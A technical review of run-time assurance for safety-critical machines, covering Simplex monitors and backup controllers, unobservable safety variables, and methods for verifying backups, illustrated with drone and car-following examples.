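# When run-time assurance fails: safety conditions that cannot be monitored and backups that are no easier to verify

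## How run-time assurance works and what it takes for granted

Run-time assurance is a method of keeping a machine safe when its control software has not been fully verified. A small trusted program monitors the machine. When the machine comes close to a state that would lead to harm, the program transfers control from the unverified software to a trusted controller, which brings the machine to safety. Engineers have built such systems for aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots. Interest has grown with machine learning because the method offers a way to use learned controllers where a failure could kill someone.

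The usual alternative is to verify the controller before it runs, by showing through proof, analysis or testing that it meets its requirements. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that designers in commercial aviation must show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this for a large neural network is usually infeasible. With run-time assurance, if the watching program and the trusted controller work, safety no longer depends on what the unverified software does, and its developers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety proof.

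The safety argument for run-time assurance rests on two conditions. The watching program must be able to observe whatever makes the situation unsafe, and the trusted controller must be easier to verify than the software it replaces. Both conditions are easy to meet in a laboratory but can be very hard to meet on a road or in crowded airspace.

### The parts, and one control cycle

The *complex function* is the high-performing but unverified controller or planner that is normally in charge. It may be a neural network or an elaborate route planner; in the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, it is the human pilot. The *monitor* is the trusted component that determines whether the complex function may keep control. The *backup function* is the trusted controller that takes over otherwise. A *switch* connects either the complex function or the backup function to the motors, brakes or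 control surfaces.

The backup function also goes by other names, including recovery controller, reversionary controller and safety controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between the first two. A recovery controller performs an emergency manoeuvre and returns control as soon as it can, while a reversionary controller takes over the rest of the job and does it less well. Engineers have more to verify in a reversionary controller because it may have to fly the aircraft home for an hour, whereas a recovery controller's pull-up lasts seconds.

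The switch must act while the backup function can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it violates no constraint, but no controller can save it. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A *sound monitor* never lets the complex function take the system out of this set.

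Control software runs in short cycles. In the simplest algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues present, one cycle goes like this:

1. The sensors supply the current state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The complex function proposes a command.
3. The monitor puts the state and the proposed command into a model of the machine's motion and calculates the state one step later.
4. If that next state lies in the recoverable set, the command goes through unchanged. If it does not, the backup function's command goes through instead.

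The safety argument is an induction over cycles. The machine starts inside the recoverable set, and every command that passes the check keeps it there. When a command fails the check, the machine is still in the set because the monitor tests each command before the machine executes it, so the backup function can keep the machine safe.

The order of the calculations also matters. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017), the backup function computes first and writes its command to the actuators' buffer. The complex function computes next, and the monitoring step then replaces the stored command only if the complex function's command is safe. If the complex function hangs or crashes, the buffer already holds a safe command.

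Some designs return control to the complex function as soon as the danger has passed, while others keep the backup in control until a separate release condition is met or a person resets the system. Still other designs do not swap controllers but alter the proposed command by the smallest amount that keeps it safe. Any of these designs can fail to intervene when needed (a *missed detection*) or intervene when not needed (a *false alarm*). A monitor that never let the complex function run would be perfectly sound, so the engineering problem is to achieve soundness while still letting the complex function run most of the time.

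### Origin in the Simplex architecture

The arrangement goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the first half of the 1990s to address the problem of upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose research department had found a better process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, the last attempt to modify that code had stopped production, and the line manager did not want another attempt.

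The standard practice for critical plants was to run the same program on several computers and take a majority vote. Voting catches a broken computer but not a bug in the program, since every copy has the same bug. It also led to what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones; if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

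Simplex lets the versions differ. A new controller may issue any command as long as the plant stays within its safety limits. If the plant strays outside them, another controller takes over. When the plant is not fail-safe, meaning a fault in it could do damage, the design includes a trusted safety controller. The team demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, an upright rod that topples unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to put bugs into the control software while it ran. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

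Simplex therefore evaluates a controller by its effect on the plant, without examining its code. The method can thus handle software that nobody can analyse, but it needs measurements of the plant. Sha and colleagues state the requirement: "We assume that the plant states are observable and controllable." This assumption is easy to meet for a pendulum. It is also modest for the semiconductor process on which Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated the method in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, because engineers install the sensors and control what enters the chamber.

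The idea takes its motto from the title of Sha (2001), "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes a system robust, and examined how reliability depends on a program's complexity and on the resources available to develop it. He proposed forward recovery, in which a simple part carries on from the present state when the complex part fails. There are few alternatives for a physical plant, because nobody can undo what it has already done.

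Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify Bubble Sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a much faster and more complicated program. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm the items are in order. If the check fails, or if a timer runs out first, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be correct even if a person took the fast program's place.

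Sorting meets both conditions about as well as any task can. The whole list is in memory, so the check can use everything relevant to correctness, and Bubble Sort is short enough to prove correct. The first condition is harder to meet when controlling a physical machine. As Sha notes, there may be no way to tell whether a control command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the resulting state would still be within the simple controller's stability margin. This check requires the state of the world, but the monitor has only sensor data.

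Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise. Sha counts the 747 control laws as simple despite their size because they have low residual complexity, meaning that little about them remains to be checked after more than 25 years of use. So "easier to verify" can mean "already verified", but only where a mature predecessor exists and the new machine operates under conditions the old one has met.

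### The three-premise rule

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA's Langley Research Center turned this reasoning into a general theorem. They proved it in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The theorem shows exactly where the reasoning uses each of the two conditions.

It uses six symbols. α is the complex function together with the motion it produces, and β is the same for the backup function. S is the safety property, which must always hold. M is the condition that the monitor checks; while M holds, the complex function may keep control. G describes states fit for handover, and the designer is free to choose it. Finally, τ is the longest time that can pass between two checks. The whole system is then

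$$\big((?M;\ m_{\tau,M}(\alpha))\ \cup\ (?\neg M;\ \beta)\big)^{*}$$

A question mark denotes a test, ∪ a choice and the star any number of repetitions. The program repeatedly checks M. If M holds, it runs the complex function for at most τ before checking M again; if M does not hold, it runs the backup function. The rule has three premises, in which "A ⊢ B" means that B follows from A and "[program] S" means that S holds after every possible run of the program.

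1. **Γ ⊢ S ∧ (M ∨ G).** The start is safe, and at the start either the monitor's condition or the handover condition holds. Γ stands for whatever the designer assumes about the start.
2. **S ⊢ [m<sub>τ,M</sub>(α)] (S ∧ (M ∨ G)).** From a safe state, every monitored run of the complex function stays safe and ends either with M still true or in a state fit for handover.
3. **G ⊢ [β\*] S.** From every state fit for handover, the backup function keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

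If all three are true, S holds in every run of the whole system.

Only the second premise involves the complex function. Proving that premise requires limits on how far the machine can move in the time τ, such as a top speed or a maximum acceleration. The proof does not require the function's code, so engineers can treat a neural network as a black box.

The second premise concerns *monitored* runs, which continue only if M was true at the last check. In the theorem, the test ?M checks the actual state of the modelled system, and nothing in the formula represents a sensor, a camera image or an estimate. A real monitor computes its answer from data, and if that answer differs from the truth about M, the real machine is running a different program from the one in the proof. Slagel and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the monitor detects trouble early enough for the backup to correct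 it, and that they set aside the difficulties of industrial deployment.

The third premise, which requires a verifiable backup, is that β preserves S when started anywhere in G. If β fails to do this, monitoring cannot compensate, because there is no further backup to switch to. The premise also depends on how accurately β models the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system moves, so the original Simplex design may not work for the damaged machine.

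Checking the first premise also requires some observation, but only once and at a time the operator chooses. For example, an aircraft can wait on the ground while someone checks it.

### One drone following another

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a second paper by Slagel and colleagues, extends the rule to systems that hand control back and applies it to drones. For these systems, a fourth premise requires M to hold again before the backup returns control. In the paper's first example, one drone follows another along a line. An unverified controller flies the follower, and the backup function only brakes. The gap between the drones must stay larger than a minimum spacing D.

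Suppose both drones fly at between 5 and 20 m/s, the follower can brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks the gap between them every 0.5 s. In the worst case, the follower is flying at 20 m/s and the leader at 5 m/s, so the gap closes at 15 m/s.

Suppose that the gap passes a check by a hair. The complex function keeps control for another half second, in which the gap can shrink by

$$15 \times 0.5 = 7.5\ \text{m}$$

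Then the next check fails and the follower brakes. The closing speed falls steadily from 15 m/s to zero in 3 s, at an average of 7.5 m/s, so the gap shrinks by a further

$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 22.5\ \text{m}$$

After that, the follower flies at 5 m/s and the leader never flies slower, so the gap cannot shrink further. The monitor must therefore hand control to the backup unless the gap exceeds D by more than 30 m.

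The 22.5 m comes from the third premise and is the room that the backup function needs, so a state is fit for handover if the gap exceeds D by at least the braking distance at the current speed. The 7.5 m comes from the second premise and covers what the complex function might do between checks. Defining S as "gap larger than D" would include a follower that is one metre outside the minimum spacing and closing at 15 m/s, which can't brake in time, like the car in front of the wall. The proof only works if S excludes such states, which we can ensure by requiring the gap to exceed D by at least the current braking distance at all times. Braking then preserves S, because the braking distance falls at least as fast as the gap does.

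Because of this margin, the monitor would brake the follower even when two drones are flying 25 m beyond the minimum spacing at exactly the same speed and are in no danger. Checking ten times a second would reduce the distance allowed for the delay from 7.5 m to 1.5 m, but the 22.5 m for braking would remain. Slagel and colleagues say they found a limit on the time between checks while proving the example.

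The example also assumes that the monitor receives the true gap, that the follower can brake at 5 m/s², and that slowing down is always safe. The last assumption holds only because the model contains no third aircraft behind the follower.

### The two conditions, and what does not count as a failure of them

The first condition is that the monitor can determine from its data, accurately enough and early enough, whether M holds. M depends on one or more *safety variables*, quantities in the world that affect whether the system is safe, such as distance, grip or airspeed. The condition fails when two situations can give the monitor the same data but the complex function can safely keep control until the next check in only one of them. In the drone example, the available braking rate is a safety variable. If icing or a weak battery cut it to 3 m/s² and no sensor registered the change, braking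 would take 37.5 m instead of 22.5 m. Even if the monitor handed over control at exactly the prescribed moment, the follower could end up as much as 15 m inside the minimum spacing.

The second condition is that engineers can establish the third premise for some backup function more easily than they could verify the complex function, and that the backup's handover states G cover the situations in which the system will need it. If the third aircraft is behind the follower, braking alone is no longer safe. A backup that finds a way out between two neighbours has to detect both, predict what they will do and plan a path, and those are the abilities that made the complex function hard to verify. Such a backup might work every time, but nobody has shown that it will, so the system's safety would still depend on an unverified function.

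Both failures differ from an ordinary bug, which makes a component depart from its specification and can be corrected without changing the design. Abdi and colleagues handle one such fault, an operating system crash that stops the backup from running, by restarting the whole computer quickly enough that the plant is unaffected. They take both conditions as given, since they explicitly assume that the backup and the decision logic are verified and that faults do not alter sensor readings.

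Late switching is a different kind of failure, which designers can fix by recalculating the threshold. If they set the drone monitor's threshold at 25 m, the follower could end up 5 m inside the minimum spacing even though the monitor measured the gap correctly and the brakes worked as specified. Designers can also raise the threshold to allow for sensor error with a known bound. If the measured gap may be wrong by up to 4 m, the threshold becomes 34 m. They can't calculate such a margin for a camera-based detector that sometimes misses the leading drone altogether, because its error has no known bound. If either of the two conditions fails, the drones can collide even when the monitor and the backup both run on time, without bugs and as specified.

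## Theory: what a monitor can guarantee when it cannot see the safety variable

In the drone example, a follower with weakened brakes gave the monitor the same data as one with full braking power. Any monitor, however sophisticated, must treat two such situations alike. Letting the complex function continue is a missed detection in the dangerous situation, while intervening is a false alarm in the harmless one. If the monitor decides at random, it will make each error some of the time. A sound monitor may never miss a danger, so it has to intervene in both situations.

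This argument leaves open how much performance soundness costs, and whether memory, extra measurements or statistics can win some of it back.

### The most permissive sound guard

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, worked out exactly how much a sound monitor can allow. They write about AI agents that act on a user's behalf, but their theorem applies to any monitor. It uses four definitions:

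- **R** is the set of worlds that might be the actual one. The designer supplies it, and it must include every world that can really occur.
- **obs(w)** is the data the monitor receives in world w.
- **A(w)** is true if the proposed action is acceptable in world w. For run-time assurance, this means that the complex function can safely keep control until the next check.
- A **guard** g maps each possible observation to 1 (allow) or 0 (refuse). It is sound if it allows the action only in worlds where A(w) is true.

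The most permissive sound guard is then

$$g^{*}_{R}(o) = 1 \iff \text{for every } w \in R:\ \ obs(w) = o \Rightarrow A(w)$$

The guard allows the action only if the action is acceptable in every world that could have produced the observation. Alglave and Cousot prove that this guard is sound and that no other sound guard allows anything it refuses. A guard that decides correctly in every world exists only if worlds that produce the same observation require the same decision. When R is a finite list, a program can compute the guard by grouping the worlds by observation and allowing the action for a group only if it is acceptable in every world in that group. Adding worlds to R can only remove permissions, so a designer who is unsure which worlds are possible can include too many and stay sound, but leaving out a possible one voids the guarantee.

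In Alglave and Cousot's example, an agent helps a user called Oma renew her passport. Oma edits the form after the agent has checked it, and nothing records the edit. The service that reports whether the form is ready returns the same message for the edited and unedited drafts, so a guard that relies on this service must accept both or reject both. They remark that "more computation over the unchanged trace cannot reveal the unrecorded edit". A second service that detects edits removes the problem.

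### What unknown grip costs

The 30 m margin from the drone example also applies to two cars with the same speeds, braking and timing. Now suppose the road may be wet, in which case the tyres allow 5 m/s², or icy, in which case they allow only 1.5 m/s². The monitor has a distance sensor and nothing that responds to grip. On ice, the margin must be

$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 1.5} = 7.5 + 75 = 82.5\ \text{m}$$

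The table applies the guard to six worlds in which the cars close at 15 m/s.

| Gap beyond D (the observation) | Available braking (hidden) | Can the complex function keep control? | Decision of the most permissive sound guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 5 m/s² | yes | allow |
| 90 m | 1.5 m/s² | yes | allow |
| 80 m | 5 m/s² | yes | hand over |
| 80 m | 1.5 m/s² | no | hand over |
| 25 m | 5 m/s² | no | hand over |
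| 25 m | 1.5 m/s² | no | hand over |

At 80 m on a wet road, the follower has 50 m more than it needs, but the guard still takes control away because the same reading could come from an icy road.

At 20 m/s, a gap of 82.5 m takes about four seconds to cover, and in dense traffic other drivers will move into it. If they leave only 50 m, a sound monitor can't let the complex function close on a slow leader at full speed on any road, wet or icy. A designer might instead set the threshold at 30 m, which works on a wet road. On ice, even if the monitor measures every gap correctly and hands over at the threshold, the follower reaches the minimum spacing while still closing at about 12.5 m/s. If that spacing is 10 m, it hits the leader at a relative speed of about 11 m/s.

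*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to stay safe without resolving such an ambiguity. Designers can exclude the dangerous world beforehand, for example by keeping the car in the garage whenever the road could freeze, but then somebody outside the monitor has to make sure there is no ice. They can restrict the complex function to actions that are safe in both worlds. In the example, limiting the car to 16.5 m/s would make 50 m sufficient on either surface, but the car would be slower. Or the system can hand over to the backup function, which helps only if the backup is itself safe in both worlds. The backup is not safe at full speed on ice with 50 m left, because braking alone takes 75 m.

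### When the data give a hint

Most hidden variables leave some trace. A thermometer doesn't measure grip, but it reads low more often on icy roads than on wet ones. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can do with such a hint:

$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \geq 1$$

Here ᾱ is the risk of a missed detection in the dangerous world, and β is the risk of a false alarm in the harmless one. δ measures how well the data separate the two worlds. It is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any one event in the data, so it is 0 if the data have the same distribution in both worlds and 1 if the data are always enough to identify the world.

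The proof starts in the harmless world, where the monitor allows the action with probability at least 1 − β. Switching to the dangerous world changes the probability of any event in the data, including this decision, by at most δ. The monitor therefore allows the action in the dangerous world, and so misses the danger, with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

With δ = 0.9, a monitor that misses the danger once in a thousand times must raise a false alarm in the harmless world at least 9.9% of the time. To bring both errors down to one in a thousand, δ would have to be at least 0.998. Wan and colleagues do not claim to be the first to state the result for δ = 0. Control theorists had stated it in 1988 as a condition of observability, under which a controller cannot meet its specification if histories it can't tell apart require conflicting decisions.

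Repeated readings can raise δ, but slowly. For a standard model of a noisy sensor, Wan and colleagues show that the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred readings raise it at most tenfold. If the two worlds give the same average reading whatever the machine does, δ stays at zero no matter how many readings the monitor takes.

### Four ways in which a safety variable can be hidden

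Whether more data, active probing or a better sensor helps depends on why the monitor cannot see the variable.

**No sensor measures the safety variable.** The car with only a distance sensor is an example. However many distance readings it takes, it still needs a sensor that responds to grip. In the finite setting, Alglave and Cousot show how to check whether a given set of sensors is sufficient, by comparing every acceptable world with every unacceptable one and confirming that at least one sensor gives different readings in the two. Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

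Probing can also work if some action makes the hidden variable affect something the machine already measures. A short press on the brake, for example, makes grip affect the measured deceleration. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar test for a humanoid robot on ground of uncertain friction, which would test the contact before stepping. If the follower brakes at 3 m/s² without skidding, the monitor can rule out the value of 1.5 m/s² and reduce its margin from 82.5 m to 45 m. The test is valid only for the road under the tyres at that moment.

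**The monitor can only estimate the safety variable from history.** When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the current camera image shows only the van, but earlier images show her. More data over time helps in this case, provided the monitor keeps it. If she was already behind the van when the car arrived, the history contains nothing about her, and the car needs a different viewpoint. It can creep forward until it sees behind the van, which Ma and colleagues give as an example of acting in order to sense.

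A compact memory may discard the part of the history that matters for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the system needs to choose a safe action. The internal state of a planner trained to make good progress may therefore no longer include the pedestrian. A monitor that reads this state instead of keeping its own record will lack the same information.

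**The safety variable is available only through learned perception.** The camera image may well contain the ice or the pedestrian, but the monitor receives the output of a neural network. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) notes that safety requirements usually refer to true quantities, such as the actual distance to an obstacle, which a vehicle can only estimate through its sensing and perception. A typical safety proof assumes that the estimated distance differs from the true one by at most some ε. The monitor can't check this assumption directly, because it doesn't have the true distance.

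Designers also have to know which direction of error is dangerous. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a following-distance rule that subtracts the leader's braking distance from the follower's stopping distance. If a learned component underestimates the grip of the leader's tyres, the leader's calculated braking distance is too long and the resulting following distance is too short. Overestimating the grip of the follower's tyres also makes the following distance too short, so a low grip estimate is a safe default only for the follower.

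More training data can reduce the error in conditions like those in the data, and a second sensor that fails in different circumstances can catch some of the remaining errors. Probing helps if a new angle gives the network an easier image. None of these remedies alone bounds the error for scenes unlike any the developers tested.

The safety variable may be a future event, such as the driver ahead braking hard. No sensor can measure a decision that the driver has not yet made. More data can improve the estimated probability of braking but cannot rule it out. A car can get some evidence by edging into a junction and seeing whether other drivers yield. But Ma and colleagues stress that waiting, creeping and accelerating each change how other road users respond, so the probe also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

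The remaining option is to restrict R by assumption. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains why Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving, does this. To guarantee that it would never hit the vehicle ahead, a car would have to assume that vehicle could brake as hard as any in the world, and so follow every vehicle as far back as it would follow a race car. The rules instead assume a reasonable maximum for braking, and the guarantee holds as long as other drivers stay within it. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) adds that a change in the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even though every vehicle has kept to the rules.

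### What memory adds and what it costs

Computer scientists study the use of history as a game. In the version of Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, a controller picks an action, an opponent that represents the surroundings picks the next state from those the action allows, and the controller receives only an observation. The controller's *knowledge* K is the set of states the system could be in, given everything so far. After action a and observation o, the new knowledge is

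$$K_{\text{new}} = \text{Post}_a(K)\ \cap\ \gamma(o)$$

Post_a(K) contains every state that action a can lead to from some state in K, and γ(o) contains the states that give observation o. The first set lets uncertainty grow as the system moves, and the second removes the states that the new observation rules out.

After the brake test, the follower's knowledge contains no icy states. If the model allows a patch of ice ahead, the next update adds them again, and the margin returns to 82.5 m. How far the follower can rely on an earlier grip measurement therefore depends on the designer's assumption about how quickly the grip can change.

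The concept of a recoverable set also has to change, because the backup needs one strategy, based only on observations, that works from every state in K. Having a safe manoeuvre for each state isn't enough, since different states may need different manoeuvres. Suppose an obstacle is either on the left or on the right and the monitor can't tell which. Swerving away from it would save the car, but without a new observation no single manoeuvre is safe in both cases.

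This makes the design problem much larger. A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ possible knowledge sets, or about a million for twenty states. A modest model of the follower with 100 values for the gap, 20 for the speed and 5 for the grip has 10,000 states, and the number of sets has more than 3,000 digits. The difficulty arises at design time, when designers have to work out from which sets a safe strategy exists. During driving, the monitor stores only its current set, which takes one bit per state.

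Chatterjee and colleagues give the standard measure of how much computation imperfect information adds in games where the controller must reach a target. The problem is PTIME-complete with perfect information, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of states, but it is EXPTIME-complete with imperfect information, so every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Games in which the controller must avoid unsafe states have the same complexity. *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) lists staying safe with probability 1 as EXPTIME-complete, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that for safety this is the same as staying safe with certainty.

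The same equivalence means that choosing actions at random does not help guarantee safety, though it can help a controller reach a target. Consider a controller that cannot distinguish between two states, one of which needs action a and the other action b. If it tosses a coin and every wrong guess merely sends it back to try again, it will eventually reach the target, but in a safety problem the first wrong guess may cause a crash.

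Any strategy that is safe for a set of possible states is also safe for every subset of it, so an algorithm can keep only the largest sets from which the controller can stay safe. Chatterjee and colleagues use this fact to avoid building all 2ⁿ sets explicitly. Their method can greatly reduce the computation for a particular system, but the worst case remains exponential.

### Diagnosability and monitorability

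Before relying on a monitor's memory of past observations, engineers need to know whether those observations will ever be enough to determine if the safety condition holds. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines two properties that describe this.

A system is *diagnosable* if, after any hidden fault, an observer can infer within a fixed number of steps that the fault has occurred. In one of Bollig's examples, a system gives the reading p at every step until a hidden fault occurs, which may happen at any point. It then gives p once more and r for ever after, so the observer can infer the fault two steps after it happened. If the reading stayed at p after the fault, the system would not be diagnosable. Bollig also describes a system that, after a fault, may give p any number of times before it changes to r. The observer will always learn of the fault eventually, but the delay has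 no limit, so this is useless to a backup function with a deadline. In the car example, every additional half second of delay can use up another 7.5 m.

An algorithm can test for diagnosability in polynomial time by searching for two runs that produce the same observations, one with the fault and one still free of it after the permitted delay. If such a pair exists, the indistinguishability argument applies. A diagnosable system may still not give the monitor enough information to choose a backup. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) therefore distinguishes diagnosable systems from isolatable ones, in which the observer can also infer the type of fault.

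*Monitorability* is a weaker requirement. A property is monitorable if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some continuation would settle whether the property holds. In Bollig's example, a system idles for a while, then either suffers a hidden error and gives the reading r for ever, or succeeds and gives the reading s for ever. The property is that an error eventually occurs. The observer has no verdict while the system idles, but the next reading could provide one, so the property is monitorable. The property that a signal recurs infinitely often is not monitorable, because no finite record can settle whether it holds.

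If the monitor can observe everything relevant, every safety property is monitorable, including "the gap never falls below D". But the monitor can prove a violation only once it has happened. Run-time assurance requires a verdict while the backup can still act, so monitorability is little evidence that a monitor will be in time. Bollig also warns that once the model includes exact times, questions about what an observer knows soon become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them.

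### Does calibrated uncertainty solve the problem?

A monitor may not need certainty if it can measure its uncertainty and intervene whenever the risk is too high. Several recent designs take this approach. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that computes an error bound from an estimator's errors on recorded runs. On a new run under the same conditions, the errors stay within that bound with a chosen probability. The controller treats each obstacle as larger by the bound, so the true state avoids the obstacle over a fixed period with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) presents a filter that aims for a similar guarantee over a whole mission. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tracks many probability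 distributions over the state, all compatible with the history, and permits an action only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe under all of them.

These methods handle noise well. They replace a guessed safety margin with one that holds with a stated probability, and they are consistent with the inequality of Wan and colleagues because they allow a small risk of a missed detection.

The stated probability is an average over all drives, though. Suppose a monitor is guaranteed to keep the car safe on 99.9% of drives, and the road is icy on one drive in 2,000. If the monitor fails on every icy drive and on no other, its failure rate is 0.05%, which is within the guarantee even though passengers have no protection on icy roads.

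The calibration also depends on the complex function. Wan and colleagues point out that a bound calibrated on one system's runs may not hold after someone replaces its planner, because the new planner may steer the machine into situations where the estimator is worse. Developers therefore can no longer retrain the complex function freely.

Even with a fixed planner, a monitor's error rate per decision can be higher than its error rate per proposal. If all proposals are dangerous, the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of them with independent errors, and the planner keeps submitting new ones until one passes, the probability of accepting a dangerous proposal is 40% within ten attempts and 92% within fifty. To address this, Wan and colleagues certify a whole set of actions at once and limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action.

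The most serious difficulty is with hazards that the model does not represent. Ma and colleagues state that better calibration cannot recover such hazards. Calibration adjusts only the probabilities of possibilities already in the model. If the model omits grip, for example, it has no probability of ice for calibration to adjust.

Ruchkin and colleagues try to narrow this gap by monitoring the assumptions behind the safety proof. For an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline, they list six, including that the vehicle moves as the model predicts and that its detector misses no obstacles. Each assumption would have its own monitor to estimate the probability that it currently holds, and a logical formula would combine the estimates. A strong current or murky water would then lower the system's confidence even though neither appears in the proof as a hazard. The combined estimate is a lower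 bound on the probability of safety only if the designers have identified every assumption that could fail.

A related problem with the theorem of Alglave and Cousot is that the most permissive guard allows an action when the observation matches no world in R, because there is then no matching world in which the action would be unacceptable. Designers can reverse this default and hand over control whenever the data match nothing in the model. This catches hazards that look unfamiliar, but it misses black ice if the model contains only wet roads and the sensors give the same readings on both. The monitor will then report high confidence and keep the 30 m threshold.

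## Theory: what it takes to verify a backup function

Even if the monitor receives every safety variable exactly and on time, the machine is safe only if the backup function can recover it from every state in which the backup may take control. Testing the backup from typical states is not enough, because the complex function is unverified and may leave the machine in an unusual state when the backup takes over.

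*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A quantity x rises or falls at a constant rate and must stay between −3 and 8. The backup makes x fall when it is between 0 and 5, makes it rise when it is between −5 and 0, and otherwise leaves the direction unchanged. If the backup takes over at 4 while x is rising, it reverses x before it reaches 8. If it takes over at 6 while x is rising, it leaves the direction unchanged and x passes 8. A tester who always starts the backup near zero would not find this fault.

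Any run of the backup that starts inside the recoverable set must therefore stay inside it. The set depends on the backup as well as on the machine. In the example, a backup that made x fall at 6 would work, and Maderbacher and colleagues have an algorithm that finds this repair. Hobbs and colleagues use the term *viability kernel* for the largest set from which some controller could keep the system safe. A particular backup usually covers only part of the kernel, and the complex function cannot use the rest.

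According to Maderbacher and colleagues, many papers on Simplex, including the original ones, assume that a verified backup and a correct switching rule already exist. How reasonable this assumption is depends mostly on the machine's equations of motion and how many variables they contain.

### Linear systems

The easiest case is a linear system, in which the state changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the state variables and the commands:

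$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

Here x is the list of state variables, u is the list of commands, and the matrices A and B hold the weights. Abdi and colleagues summarise the classical method for such systems:

1. Engineers write the safety limits, and the limits of the sensors and actuators, as linear constraints.
2. An optimisation program takes the constraints and the model and returns two matrices, K and P.
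3. K defines the backup function, which issues the command u = Kx.
4. P defines a quantity xᵀPx that is zero at the resting point and always falls while the backup is in control. The states where it is below 1 form an ellipsoid that lies within all the limits.
5. The complex function may do anything inside the ellipsoid. When the state approaches the boundary, the monitor switches to the backup.

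The backup can't leave the ellipsoid, because xᵀPx would have to rise for that to happen. Hobbs and colleagues give an example with two variables, a position p and a speed v, which must both stay between −1 and 1. The backup applies an acceleration of −p − v, which pushes the mass back towards the middle and damps its motion. The quantity that plays the part of xᵀPx is

$$V = 1.2p^2 + 0.2pv + 1.1v^2$$

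Substituting the equations of motion gives its rate of change under the backup:

$$\dot{V} = -0.2p^2 - 2v^2$$

This is negative everywhere except at rest in the middle, so one line of algebra covers infinitely many starting states and unlimited time. The ellipse V < 1 fills about 69% of the permitted square. Some of the remaining states, such as position 1 with speed 1, cannot be saved, but the backup could save others.

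The computation needed also grows slowly as variables are added. P contains 3 separate numbers for a system with two variables and 55 for one with ten, which is still a small problem for an optimisation program. Abdi and colleagues mention that engineers have used the method for automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16. But the proof covers only the linear model, and most machines behave linearly only near one operating point.

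### Barrier certificates

For nonlinear systems, engineers can look for a *barrier certificate*. This is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and that the backup never allows to fall below zero. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the second requirement as

$$\dot{h} + \sigma(h) \geq 0$$

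where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The closer h comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

The drone example already contains a barrier certificate. Let g be the gap, v the follower's speed and v_L the leader's speed, which is never below 5 m/s. Then take

$$h = g - D - \frac{(v-5)^2}{10}$$

The last term is the distance the follower needs to brake to 5 m/s. While it brakes at 5 m/s², h changes at the rate v_L − 5, which is never negative. So if h is at least zero when the backup takes over, the gap stays at least D from then on.

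Damare and colleagues also derive the switching rule from the certificate. In each control period, the monitor predicts the value of h one period ahead under the proposed command and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, the monitor switches to the backup. A further check ensures that the state will stay within the range for which the error bound holds. This takes little computation because the monitor does not simulate the backup. They tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, with a neural network as the complex function and a standard proportional voltage controller as the backup. The voltage stayed within its limits even when they attacked the neural network.

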